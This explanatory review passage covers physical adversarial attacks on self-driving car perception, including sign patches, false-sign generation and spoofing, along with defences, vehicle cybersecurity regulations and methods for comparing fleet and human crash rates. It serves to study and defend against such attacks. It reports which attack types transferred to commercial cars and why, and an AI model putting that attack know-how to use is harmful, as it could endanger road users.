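Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested the same three original attacks on cars sold in the United States. They used four models from 2023 and 2024 that recognise signs with a camera. The four came from a list of five candidates from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, but the researchers do not reveal which four they tested or how each performed.

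The researchers couldn't examine the cars' software, so they designed patches to fool two public detectors and relied on the patches also working on the cars. They tested 30 combinations of sign, attack, detector and car, three times each. They counted an attack as successful if the dashboard failed to show the stop sign before the car passed it, or the speed limit as the car passed the sign.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any run. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer success rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Jia and colleagues' patches failed on all four models, although the team had reported success against a production car.

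The other two combinations hid the stop sign from the same car every time. One of them used an RP2 patch whose transfer rate was only 18.9% in its original paper. Neither attack could hide a speed limit sign from that car. A low average can therefore hide a serious weakness in one function of one model, and an attacker who can buy or rent the car can look for that weakness in advance.

Three runs per combination are enough to reveal a weakness this consistent, but not to rule out an attack that works one time in ten. The researchers also had to recreate the attacks because the original teams had not released their code. For safety, they drove at only 5 mph on the roof of a car park. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at that speed, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so each car had many more chances to detect the sign than it would have on a road.

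### Cars that remember signs

One of those chances may be enough. The researchers showed a sign to each stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars behaved in every run as if the sign were still there, until they had passed its position. A tracker, by contrast, typically keeps a missing object for less than three seconds.

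This memory makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. Suppose the camera takes 20 frames of a sign, the frames are independent, and the car remembers any sign it detects in a single frame. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time per frame has to succeed in all 20:

> P(real sign stays hidden) = 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

An appearing attack that works only 10% of the time per frame needs just one success:

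> P(false sign appears) = 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Real frames are correlated. Consecutive frames show the sign from almost the same distance and in the same light, so an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. If all 20 frames always had the same outcome, the hiding attack would succeed 90% of the time and the appearing attack 10%. The true rates should lie between these rates and those for independent frames.

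The two metrics Wang, Xie and colleagues propose take a middle position:

> SysHA = ∏ fᵢ^(d / nvt)
>
> SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(d / nvt)

SysHA estimates the system-level success rate of a hiding attack, and SysAA estimates the same for an appearing attack. The researchers divide an approach of length *d* into *n* equal stretches, and *fᵢ* is the component-level success rate in stretch *i*. The car's speed is *v*, and *t* is the shortest time in which it can memorise a sign. The car travels *vt* metres in that time, so it has *d* / (*vt*) chances to memorise the sign during the approach. The exponent divides these chances equally among the stretches, and the symbol ∏ means the results for all stretches are multiplied together. In effect, the formulas treat all frames within one chance as having the same outcome, and separate chances as independent.

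A car that approaches a sign from 30 metres away at 30 mph, and needs half a second to memorise it, has about 4.5 chances to do so. A hiding attack with a 90% success rate throughout the approach then has a SysHA of 62%, and an appearing attack with a 10% rate has a SysAA of 38%. At the 5 mph of the car park test, the car would have about 27 chances, and the same hiding attack would have a SysHA of only 6%. The commercial test therefore probably understates how well hiding attacks would work at road speed.

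The researchers applied the metrics to printed stop signs, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memorisation times of up to one second. The table compares the results with the usual average over frames.

| Hiding attack | Average over frames | SysHA |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, white-box | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao, white-box | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Jia, white-box | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| Average of all three, transferred to six other detectors | 39.1% | 12.6% |

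Judged frame by frame in the white-box test, Zhao's hiding attack was about three times as successful as the same team's appearing attack. With memory taken into account, the appearing attack did better, scoring 87.6% to the hiding attack's 45.1%. When the researchers transferred the attacks to other detectors, the appearing attack scored 64.2% and the hiding attack 12.4%.

SysHA is a good measure of whether a sign eventually appears on the dashboard, but it is too strict a test of whether an attack can keep a car from stopping in time. It counts a hiding attack as a failure even if the car first detects the sign 8 metres away, when it can no longer stop from 30 mph. In the new tests, Zhao's white-box patch hid the sign in at least 99% of frames between 15 and 30 metres and did worse only at closer range. By the reasoning of the 2023 study, a car using that detector and travelling at 30 mph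 would probably have failed to stop before the line. The 2023 test used sign images supplied by Zhao's team, while the new tests used a recreated version that worked better, so the outcome also depends on which pattern an attacker prints.

Memory also doesn't fully explain why the commercial cars resisted the patches. The only car without memory withstood all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the car that missed stop signs had memory. Another reason is probably that the patches transfer poorly to the manufacturers' private detectors, although nobody outside those companies can check.

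### False signs on commercial cars

If memory helps appearing attacks, they should work better on commercial cars than hiding attacks did. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with DiffSign, which uses an image generator to create patterns that resemble graffiti or advertising. In a survey of 121 people, 21% took these patterns for real signs, while 90% took an actual sign for a real one.

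Ma and colleagues drove cars from two leading brands past printed posters, ten times for each arrangement, and moved the cars away between runs to clear their memory. One pattern was meant to register as a 5 km/h speed limit and another as a "children crossing" sign. The false sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of runs. They designed the patterns without access to the cars' software, so the result is strong evidence that an appearing attack can transfer to commercial products.

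The cars and attack methods differed from those in the hiding study, so the gap between 97% and 6.67% does not measure the effect of memory alone. A sign can also appear on the display without changing how the car drives. If the car only informs the driver, the driver can ignore an absurd limit. The consequences could be serious if the car slows automatically on a motorway, but the researchers did not test that.

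In simulation, on the platform built by Shen and colleagues, a false stop sign made with DiffSign stopped the car in all ten runs, while false signs from earlier attacks never did. The simulated car detected one of the earlier signs only at short range, too late to affect its driving. In an outdoor comparison, that sign worked from about 15 metres and DiffSign from as far as 30. A single detection may put a false sign on a dashboard, but to make the car stop, an attacker also has to trigger the detection early enough.

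### Errors that fade and errors that spread

Stop signs are a relatively simple case because the correct response is always to stop. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers, covers a wider range of errors and traces how an error in one part of a modular system affects the parts that depend on it.

Real driving software often corrects errors that would cause trouble in a simplified test system. For example, some researchers have attacked a neural network that predicts where other vehicles will go, but the Apollo driving software uses that network only when a vehicle is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise it relies mainly on the lanes. Another attack makes a parked car seem about to pull out, but Apollo does not predict paths for objects that are barely moving. Both attacks could succeed against the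 network alone and have no effect on a car running the full software.

Whether a fooled detector leads to hard braking or a crash also depends on the circumstances. A false obstacle has to appear close to the car's path to cause hard braking, and close objects are the hardest to fake because the sensors record them in the most detail. Zhang and colleagues conclude that misread signs lead to a collision or sudden braking only in carefully designed scenarios. A car that runs a stop sign breaks the law, but it can cause a crash only if there is crossing traffic or a pedestrian.

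Tracking can also make an error worse. Zhang and colleagues took recorded driving data and changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle". The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object, and after half a second it deleted the original car and its movement history. The prediction software then had too little history to forecast where the vehicle was going, even though the vehicle had been in view the whole time. This test shows how an error spreads, but not how reliably a patch could cause one, because the researchers inserted the wrong labels directly.

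*ControlLoc* (2024) uses a physical patch to attack detection and tracking together, rather than trying to defeat the tracker with a long gap in detection. The attack succeeded in 77.5% of physical tests on average, including tests with a real vehicle outdoors. In simulations with industry-grade driving software, it caused a collision or an unnecessary emergency stop 81.3% of the time. A tracker that makes short hiding attacks harmless can therefore still be exploited by an attack designed for it.

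Most of this evidence concerns one sensor at a time. The review by Zhang and colleagues covers 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, only four of which researchers had tested against sensor fusion. The evidence therefore applies more to camera-only cars than to robotaxis that also carry lidar and radar.

### Tests on moving vehicles

An experiment can use a moving car without testing the whole driving system. Cao, Zhang and colleagues used a car approaching at about 7 km/h to film a person holding one of their printed patches. They ran the detector on recorded video, so its output did not control the car. The patch hid the person from the detector for much longer than rival patches did. How much that matters depends on where in the approach the detector fails, because a car braking moderately needs less than a metre to stop from 7 km/h but about 32 metres from 50 km/h.

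In a closed-loop test, the system's output moves the vehicle, which changes what its sensors record next. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) reports closed-loop tests on small research cars that steer by a single camera. Lane lines projected onto the floor substantially changed the cars' steering. Unlike most other attacks in the study, this one required no access to the car's software. But the cars moved at only 1 to 2 metres per second and had no defences, so the experiment provides little evidence about commercial vehicles.

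The closest equivalent at larger scale is the lidar test in which an automated vehicle drove into an inflatable car at walking pace. The JackZebra hijacking attack on end-to-end models was also closed-loop, but its only physical test used toy-scale cars.

Such tests are rare partly because they are dangerous and expensive. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes attacks on a test vehicle that builds its own map of the road as it drives. The researchers needed special permission to use closed roads in an industrial park. One person operated the vehicle, another watched for traffic while holding a remote emergency brake, and a third handled the attack equipment. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a cheaper approach that connects simulated attacks to physical vehicles, so researchers can test a real car's response without recreating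 the whole scene.

Outsiders can also test a commercial car without help from its manufacturer. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), researchers ran Tesla's Full Self-Driving on the Mcity test track at 20 mph. A dummy vehicle turned left in front of the car in some tests, and a child dummy crossed its path in others. The car passed all ten tests using only its own sensors and software. These tests included no attacks, so they don't measure how well the car resists them, but researchers could add a patch to the same tests and compare how often the car stopped with and without it.

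None of the experiments described here attacked a robotaxi, and the results from ordinary cars may not apply to one. The stop signs on the car park roof were not on any map, whereas a robotaxi's map may already include the sign an attacker wants to hide. A map gives less protection against a false sign, because the car also has to obey temporary signs that are not on the map.

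## What defends a car against these attacks?

Pulse fingerprints, extra lidars and a memory for signs each make some attacks harder, but they do little when a camera misreads a patched sign throughout the approach. Defenses against that error can work during the network's training, when an image arrives, when the software compares results, or when the car brakes.

How well a defence works depends heavily on whether the attacker knows about it. An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the defence. Researchers have tested many defences only against attacks that weren't designed to get around them, which tends to make the defences look more effective than they are.

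### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training shows the network attacked images together with the correct answers. In the notation of the general attack formula, the engineer solves this problem:

> choose model f so as to minimise the average of [ the maximum, over d in D, of L( f(x + d), y ) ]

The inner step finds the most damaging change *d* for the current model, and the outer step adjusts the model to withstand it. The most damaging change depends on the model, so the software should repeat both steps throughout training. Repeating them takes too long for patches on object detectors, so researchers usually compute a set of patches in advance.

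Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, retrained a YOLOv5 detector this way on everyday photographs, half of them with patches. Computing 25 patches took about 113 hours on one graphics card. On the patches used in training, the share of objects the detector missed fell from 62.1% to 16.2%. But when the researchers repeated the attack on the retrained detector, it missed 58.8% of objects with the new patches. The retraining therefore gave almost no protection against an attacker who computes new patches for the retrained detector.

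Even the 16.2% may be too favourable. The retrained detector's mean average precision was 0.755 on images with familiar patches but only 0.468 on clean images, which suggests that the test reused images from training. The method adds no delay on the road, and overall accuracy on clean images hardly changed. However, the share of detections that were correct fell from 74.4% to 70.9%, and more false detections could make a car brake needlessly more often.

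*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* trains a network to tie its internal representation of each sign to a written description of the sign's shape, colours and symbols, without using attacked images. The text component is discarded after training, so it adds no delay. On German signs, accuracy rose by up to 12.5 percentage points under shadow attacks and by 2 to 5 points under patch attacks.

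The same study tested nine older defences, and each made at least one network less accurate under at least one attack. For instance, compressing the image raised one network's accuracy under patches by 8.7 points but lowered it under shadows by 11.8. The researchers computed all the attacks using other networks, so they did not test attacks designed for the improved network.

### Guarantees against small patches

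A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the answer, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. PatchCleanser (2022) gets this guarantee by covering parts of the image with blank squares. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026)

applies the method to pictures of German traffic signs, using 36 overlapping squares arranged so that at least one fully covers any square patch of up to 2.4% of the pixels. If a 75-centimetre sign spans the picture, such a patch is about 12 centimetres wide.

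The software classifies the picture 36 times, covering a different square each time, and accepts the answer if all 36 results match. If they don't, it returns to each covered picture that gave a minority answer and covers a second square as well, trying every possible position. It accepts a minority answer only if that answer never changes, and otherwise uses the majority answer.

Suppose a patch makes a "30" sign look like "80" to the classifier. If the first square covers the patch, the answer is "30" wherever the second square goes. If the first square misses the patch and the answer is "80", it changes to "30" when the second square covers the patch. The software therefore settles on "30", whether or not it was the majority answer.

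The proof holds only if the classifier can still read the clean sign when any one square or any pair of squares covers it, which makes 666 combinations. An ordinarily trained network passed this check on 4.8% of pictures, because a square over the middle of a speed limit sign hides the digits. After Saxena and colleagues trained the network on covered signs, it passed on 60.0%. For those pictures, no single patch within the size limit can change the network's answer. The other 40% have no guarantee, though many attacks on them may still fail.

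The defence lowers accuracy on clean signs, from 99.2% for an ordinary network without it to 93.7% for the specially trained network with it. On signs with computed patches, the ordinary network classified 76.6% correctly and the defended network 85.7%. These patches were digital and designed without taking the defence into account. The guarantee does not cover two separate stickers or a poster over the whole sign, both of which Eykholt and colleagues used in 2017. It also assumes that the car has already found the sign.

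Delay is another problem. The software needs 36 runs when all the answers agree, but an attacker can force many more. If each run took a millisecond, 666 runs would take two thirds of a second, during which a car doing 50 km/h travels about 9 metres. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) needs only one round of covering. On general photographs with patches taking up 2% of the pixels, it certified 75.5% of images, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser on the same type of network.

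*ObjectSeeker* (2022) extends this idea to object detectors. It blanks out everything on one side of a line, runs the detector on the rest, and repeats this for 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines. Some of the parts left visible will contain the object but not the patch. The table shows the share of objects in everyday photographs that no square patch covering 1% of the pixels could hide.

| Detector | Patch far from object | Patch close to object | Patch on object |
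|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOR | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| Swin | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |

The last column matters most for driving, since attackers put patches on signs, vehicles and T-shirts. The standard is lenient, because finding even a tiny part of the object counts as a detection. Accuracy on clean images fell by only about one point. The extra detector runs take many times the normal computation, though the system could handle 25 images a second with eight graphics processors and other optimisations.

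A weaker guarantee is sometimes easier to provide. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certifies only that the software will raise an alarm if a patch causes a harmful error. After an alarm, the car still has to choose what to do without a reliable output from that software.

### Finding and removing patches

Most practical defences offer no proof that they work. They look for a region that resembles a patch, for example because its texture is unusually busy, and paint over it before the detector runs. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine of these defences and two certified ones on pedestrian detection.

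Without a defence, the 11 detectors' average precision for people was about 31 out of 100 against patches designed for each of them. The three best defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised it to around 76. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for driving, but NutNet was among the fastest. In a separate test with one patch per image and the YOLOv3 detector, NutNet scored 87 and *ObjectSeeker* 69, so *ObjectSeeker*'s proof comes with lower ordinary performance.

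Adaptive attacks got past many of these defences. SAC, the fastest, was easy to bypass, while PAD held up well. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to its complex segmentation model, which makes it hard for an attacker to compute useful gradients. That may only slow down a determined attacker, since black-box attacks do not need gradients.

Patches that look like ordinary pictures were also hard to remove, although they did less damage in the first place. Training the defences on a wider range of patches helped considerably, even against some types that were not in the training data.

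The researchers photographed 30 printed patches from 3 to 9 metres away, and the defences that worked on digital images generally worked on these photographs too. PAD was an exception because it often mistook people for patches and painted over them. In a car, that error would hide a pedestrian even when there was no attack.

### Detecting attacks on end-to-end models

An end-to-end driving model may not produce a list of objects for a defence to inspect, so *AD²* examines the camera images directly. The study first measured how much attacks harm two such models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. The attacks altered only the camera images.

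The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation. Hitting another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7, so a car that does both once and finishes the route scores 42. The table shows the scores under simulated blur of the kind that sound waves can cause. The simulator supplied 20 frames a second.

| Frames blurred | Transfuser | Interfuser |
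|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Interfuser has a safety controller that restricts its actions, which may explain why it handled occasional blur better. The controller also made it drive so cautiously that it ran out of time on the route even when it wasn't attacked.

The other two attacks, simulated electromagnetic interference and faint digital noise that creates ghost objects, had erratic results. Interfuser scored 100 with moderate interference in every frame, which is higher than its score with no interference. All the tests used one route of 1,130 metres, so chance probably explains much of that variation. The collapse under continuous blur is too large to dismiss as chance.

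The proposed detector compares images from three cameras with overlapping views, and compares each set of images with the previous set. A neural network learns how the images normally agree and labels the input as clean or as one of the three attacks. It labelled all 4,450 test examples correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds per example, a negligible delay.

However, the detector was trained on the same three attacks, and the attackers did not know about it. It raised no false alarms on 1,780 clean examples, but the true rate could still be about one in 600, which at 20 frames a second would mean a false alarm every half minute. The study suggests that the car could respond to an alarm by stopping safely, but an attacker who only wants to stop traffic could then set off the alarm.

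### Checking one result against another

Some defences use results that the car already computes. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the output of an object detector with that of a segmentation model, which marks each object's pixels. If only one model detects a pedestrian, the image is suspect. The check needs no attacked images or extra training, but the car has to run both models. An attacker who knows about the check must fool both models in the same way, which is harder but possible, as shown by the traffic cones that fooled camera and lidar at once.

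Disagreement does not always mean an attack. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), an altered stop sign made detections flicker and caused several models to disagree. A small change in the sun's height could have a similar effect. A car can reasonably slow down in both cases, but a system that treats every disagreement as an attack would raise many false alarms.

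Some defenses compare what the car perceives over time and flag changes that could not happen on a real road. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) describes Hudson, a driving agent based on a language model, which detected when a stop sign ahead appeared to turn into a speed limit sign. In another case, the vehicle in front was suddenly misidentified as a stop sign, and Hudson kept driving instead of halting. This works when the car first identifies the object correctly. A patch that fools the detector from the first frame produces the same wrong answer throughout, so there is no change to detect.

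A car can check its sensors against a map, which does not depend on what the camera sees at that moment. In *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) use a map to detect false satellite positioning signals. The camera measures where the car is between the lane lines, and the software compares this with where the satellite position puts the car on a high-precision map. If the two don't match, the car relies on its other sources. But if the attacker also shifts where the lane lines appear to be, the camera can no longer reliably check the satellite position. An up-to-date map could also reveal a missing stop sign.

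### Braking late, and braking independently

Some patches only delay detection, and a car can make up for part of the delay by braking harder. Romano Martinez, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 85 km/h. With an altered sign and constant braking, it stopped about 10 metres past the sign. They then calculated the braking from the car's speed *v* and its distance *d* from the sign:

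> required deceleration = v² / (2d)

With this change, the car stopped 7 metres before the sign. A side camera that triggered full braking when it recognised the sign also stopped the car, 3 metres before the sign, but the attacker had not designed the pattern to fool that camera. With both measures, the car typically stopped in about 2.7 seconds, an average deceleration of nearly 9 metres per second squared. That is close to the tyres' limit and risks a rear-end crash.

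Automatic emergency braking is a more general defense because it reacts to an imminent collision, whatever caused it. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* tests how much it helps OpenPilot. The study ran entirely in simulation and injected errors into the network's output, with sizes based on earlier attacks, instead of using real patches.

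The simulated car approached a slower vehicle at 50 mph (80 km/h). In some runs, an imaginary patch on that vehicle made it seem 10 to 38 metres further away. In others, a patch on the road shifted the planned steering, and a third set combined both attacks. Each type of attack had 120 runs, covering six traffic situations such as sudden braking and another car cutting in.

The emergency brake works from the time to collision:

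> time to collision = distance to the vehicle ahead / closing speed

The system applies 90% of full braking when the time to collision, in seconds, falls below the car's speed in metres per second divided by 3.8. It applies 95% below speed / 5.8 and full braking below speed / 9.8. If the car is doing 20 metres per second and is 14 metres behind a vehicle doing 13, the time to collision is 14 / 7, or 2 seconds. At this speed the three thresholds are 5.3, 3.4 and 2.04 seconds, so the system brakes fully.

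At such close range the simulated patch adds 38 metres to the distance. If the emergency brake uses that false figure, it calculates a time to collision of 52 / 7, or 7.4 seconds, and does not brake. The collision warning also fails, because it should sound only when the time to collision is below 5.4 seconds. That threshold is the driver's reaction time of 2.5 seconds plus the time the driver needs to brake to a halt at 7 metres per second squared.

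The researchers compared cars with no emergency braking, emergency braking that relied on the attacked data, and emergency braking with an independent, secure source of data. They also simulated a driver who braked or steered 2.5 seconds after a warning or an obvious danger, and a check that blocked extreme control commands. Without any of these safeguards, every attacked run ended in an accident. The table gives the share of accidents that each combination prevented.

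| Safeguards | Distance attack | Steering attack | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking, attacked data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| Emergency braking, independent data | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Driver alone | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver and command check | 45.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| Driver, command check and emergency braking, attacked data | 50.8% | 47.3% | 50.0% |
| Driver, command check and emergency braking, independent data | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |

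The 40.0% figure for a driver alone is doubtful because the study's accident and prevention rates for that case add up to only 92%.

Under the distance attack, emergency braking prevented a fifth of the accidents without independent data and all of them with it. The researchers therefore stress that emergency braking needs its own sensor. But they assumed this sensor was secure, and a real radar or lidar can also be attacked. Such a system also can't recognize a stop sign, so it would act only if something was in the way.

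Steering attacks were much harder to stop. Emergency braking does not steer, and it prevented some lane departures only because the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead and braked before it left the lane. A driver who reacted within one second prevented 77.5% of the accidents from steering attacks, but one who took 3.5 seconds prevented 40%. One combination of safeguards normally prevented 47% of these accidents, but only 18% on a simulated surface as slippery as ice.

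Under the combined attack, a driver alone did better than a driver with more safeguards. The researchers attribute this to the emergency brake, which overrides the driver. That can't be the whole explanation, because the driver did worst with only the command check added, without the brake. Whatever the cause, the result suggests that safeguards can interfere with each other.

All these figures have two limitations. In 120 runs without an attack, OpenPilot crashed 12 times, 10 of them when the vehicle ahead braked to a stop, so the attacks did not cause every accident in the attacked runs. The simulated driver always noticed the danger and followed fixed rules, whereas real drivers may be distracted and a Level 4 car has no driver.

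### What the rules require

UN Regulation No. 155, in force since 2021, is the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity. It requires manufacturers to run an approved system for managing cyber risks, assess the risks to each vehicle type, test that their protections work, and monitor for attacks after sale. The EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024.

An annex to the regulation lists threats that manufacturers must consider, most of which concern communications, software updates and unauthorised access. It also includes false satellite positioning messages and tampering with the information a sensor collects, but its example of tampering is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. A manufacturer could reasonably include deceptive signs or lidar spoofing in its risk assessment, but the regulation sets no test for either.

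ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard from 2021, describes how to carry out such an assessment. Engineers identify what an attacker could damage, rate how serious and how feasible each attack is, and decide how to treat the risk. The standard is voluntary, but manufacturers commonly use it to show that they comply with Regulation No. 155. It prescribes a process, and manufacturers choose the defences and tests.

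Rules for automated driving differ more from place to place:

- **EU.** Regulation 2022/1426 sets the approval requirements for fully automated vehicles, including tests of how they respond to obstacles and other traffic. None of these tests involves an adversarial patch or a spoofed lidar. The EU's AI Act does name adversarial examples as a threat that high-risk AI systems must withstand, but it largely exempts vehicles that fall under EU type approval. The European Commission must take its requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules.
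- **UK.** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for self-driving cars to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It leaves the technical details to later regulations, which the government planned to complete in 2027.
- **US.** Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no federal standard covers attacks on perception. The road safety regulator's 2022 guidance on cybersecurity comes closest to the subject. It advises companies to consider altered road signs, blinded cameras, and jamming or spoofing of lidar, but it is not binding.
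- **China.** The mandatory standard GB 44495-2024 has applied to newly approved models since January 2026. It includes technical tests as well as management duties, but these concern external connections, communications, software updates and data.

None of these texts requires a car to pass a test against a deceptive sign or a lidar spoofer before it goes on the road. The UN, the EU, the UK and China were working on further rules for automated driving in 2026, and these could add such a test. The test would have to change regularly to be useful, because manufacturers could otherwise train their cars to recognise the test patterns while leaving the cars vulnerable to new ones.

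## How can self-driving cars and human drivers be compared fairly?

How much attacks matter for road safety depends partly on how safe self-driving cars are when they aren't attacked. The usual way to measure this is to divide a fleet's crashes by the miles it has driven and compare the result with a human benchmark, which is the crash rate of human drivers on similar roads in similar places. A few choices about what to count can make the same fleet look better or worse than human drivers.

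### Crashes and crashed vehicles

In 2022 Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles, and police reports covered about 5.93 million crashes involving 10.53 million vehicles. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, show that these figures give two very different rates:

> 5.93 million crashes / 3.2 trillion miles = 1.9 crashes per million miles
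>
> 10.53 million crashed vehicles / 3.2 trillion miles = 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles

Only the second figure, the crashed-vehicle rate, is comparable with a company's record. Waymo explains why on its safety data page. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A company divides the number of crashes its cars are in by the miles those cars drive, so its rate corresponds to the one crash in 100 miles that each driver had.

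An analyst who used the first rate would therefore conclude that a fleet with 2.5 crashes per million miles crashes about a third more often than people do, when the correct rate shows that it crashes about a quarter less often. Scanlon and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, list five earlier publications that made this mistake. Waymo benefits from the correction, but the arithmetic is sound.

### What counts as a crash

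Most public data on American self-driving crashes come from the Standing General Order, a rule that the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued in 2021. Companies named in the order must report certain crashes if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current thresholds:

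- **Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5).** Companies must report any crash that involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag, a tow truck, or a blow to a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. They must also report lesser crashes if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if their car hit something, or if no other vehicle was involved.
- **Driver assistance (Level 2).** Companies must report only the serious crashes in the first list, and not those in which a tow truck was the only sign of severity. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises that last exemption, which dates from 2025.

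The $1,000 threshold also dates from 2025. Before that, companies running automated cars had to report any damage, so counts of minor crashes before and after the change are not directly comparable.

Crash reports filed under NHTSA's standing order do not give a crash rate, because companies don't have to report how many miles their cars drove. NHTSA expects about 5,400 reports a year involving automated driving systems and 3,700 involving Level 2 systems, but Level 2 systems are in millions of cars. Manufacturers may also never hear about a Level 2 crash in a customer's car. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* notes that a company whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than a rival because it learns of more.

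In 2026 NHTSA declined to add mileage to the crash reports. It describes the order requiring them as an early warning of defects, not a basis for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns against using records collected for one purpose to support a stronger claim. Since few operators publish their mileage, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates.

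The human data have the opposite problem, because many crashes are missing. Police record a crash in California if the damage exceeds $1,000, in Arizona if it exceeds $300, and in Pennsylvania if a vehicle has to be towed. Drivers often don't call the police even when a crash meets the threshold. NHTSA estimates that about 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with injuries go unreported.

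If police reports cover only 68% of injury crashes, dividing the reported rate by 0.68 corrects for the unreported ones. On American surface streets (roads other than motorways), this raises the human rate from 1.21 to about 1.76 crashed vehicles per million miles. The correction favours self-driving cars, but it cannot by itself explain a very large gap. Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury crashes, for example, would still be about 74% without it.

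For minor crashes, whether a self-driving fleet appears safer than human drivers can depend on the correction for unreported crashes. Scanlon and colleagues calculated the human crash rate using NHTSA's estimate that 60% go unreported, and again using a figure of 84% from a study that recorded volunteers' driving. The first gave 8.9 crashed vehicles per million miles and the second gave 19.8. A fleet with a rate of 12 would be a third higher than the first human rate and 40% lower than the second.

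Comparisons based on airbag deployments or serious injuries are more reliable, because people are more likely to report such crashes. Even so, a San Francisco project that checked hospital records found no police report for 39% of severely injured vehicle occupants. Tow-aways are a poor measure of severity, since a company may tow a self-driving car that has only a damaged sensor.

Waymo also leaves out crashes in which its car was legally parked or nothing touched it. This matches police data, which do not count such vehicles either, but the comparison therefore misses any crash between other vehicles that a Waymo car causes or contributes to without being hit.

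### Where and when the fleet drives

Human crash rates vary widely by city and type of road. On surface streets, drivers in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often per mile as drivers in Boston, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026). Across 50 urban areas, the fatal crash rate is 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on motorways. A system that people use mainly on motorways will therefore look safer than average driving even if it makes no difference to safety.

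A fair comparison also has to account for where in a city the cars are driven. Suppose human drivers have 10 crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. Their overall rate is 4 crashes per million miles. A robotaxi fleet that drives three quarters of its miles in the centre and has 6 crashes per million miles has a rate 50% higher than that. But human drivers who divided their miles the same way as the fleet would have a rate of 8, so the fleet's rate is 25% lower than theirs would be.

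Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, turn this reasoning into a general formula:

> adjusted benchmark = Σ (fleet miles in area s × human crash rate in area s) / total fleet miles

One study divided three American counties into cells of about 1.3 square kilometres and estimated the human crash rate in each from police reports and traffic counts. It then weighted each cell's rate by the miles Waymo drove there. This raised the estimated human rate for police-reported crashes from 5.86 to 8.08 crashed vehicles per million miles in San Francisco, and from 4.31 to 4.91 in the county that includes Phoenix.

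The adjustment can also lower the human benchmark, as it did for Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco, which were mostly in the quieter Sunset district. Analysts therefore have to recalculate the benchmark as the service area grows.

Chen and colleagues adjusted separately for the time of day in San Francisco, using human data from 2016. The last column of the table compares the human rate of police-reported crashes in each period with the all-day average.

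| Time | Share of human miles | Share of Waymo miles | Human crash rate (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 am – 6 am | 2.8% | 5.6% | 1.31 |
| 6 am – 9 am | 14.9% | 9.0% | 0.66 |
| 9 am – 3:30 pm | 37.9% | 15.7% | 0.96 |
| 3:30 pm – 6:30 pm | 20.4% | 29.2% | 0.99 |
| 6:30 pm – 3 am | 24.1% | 40.5% | 1.25 |

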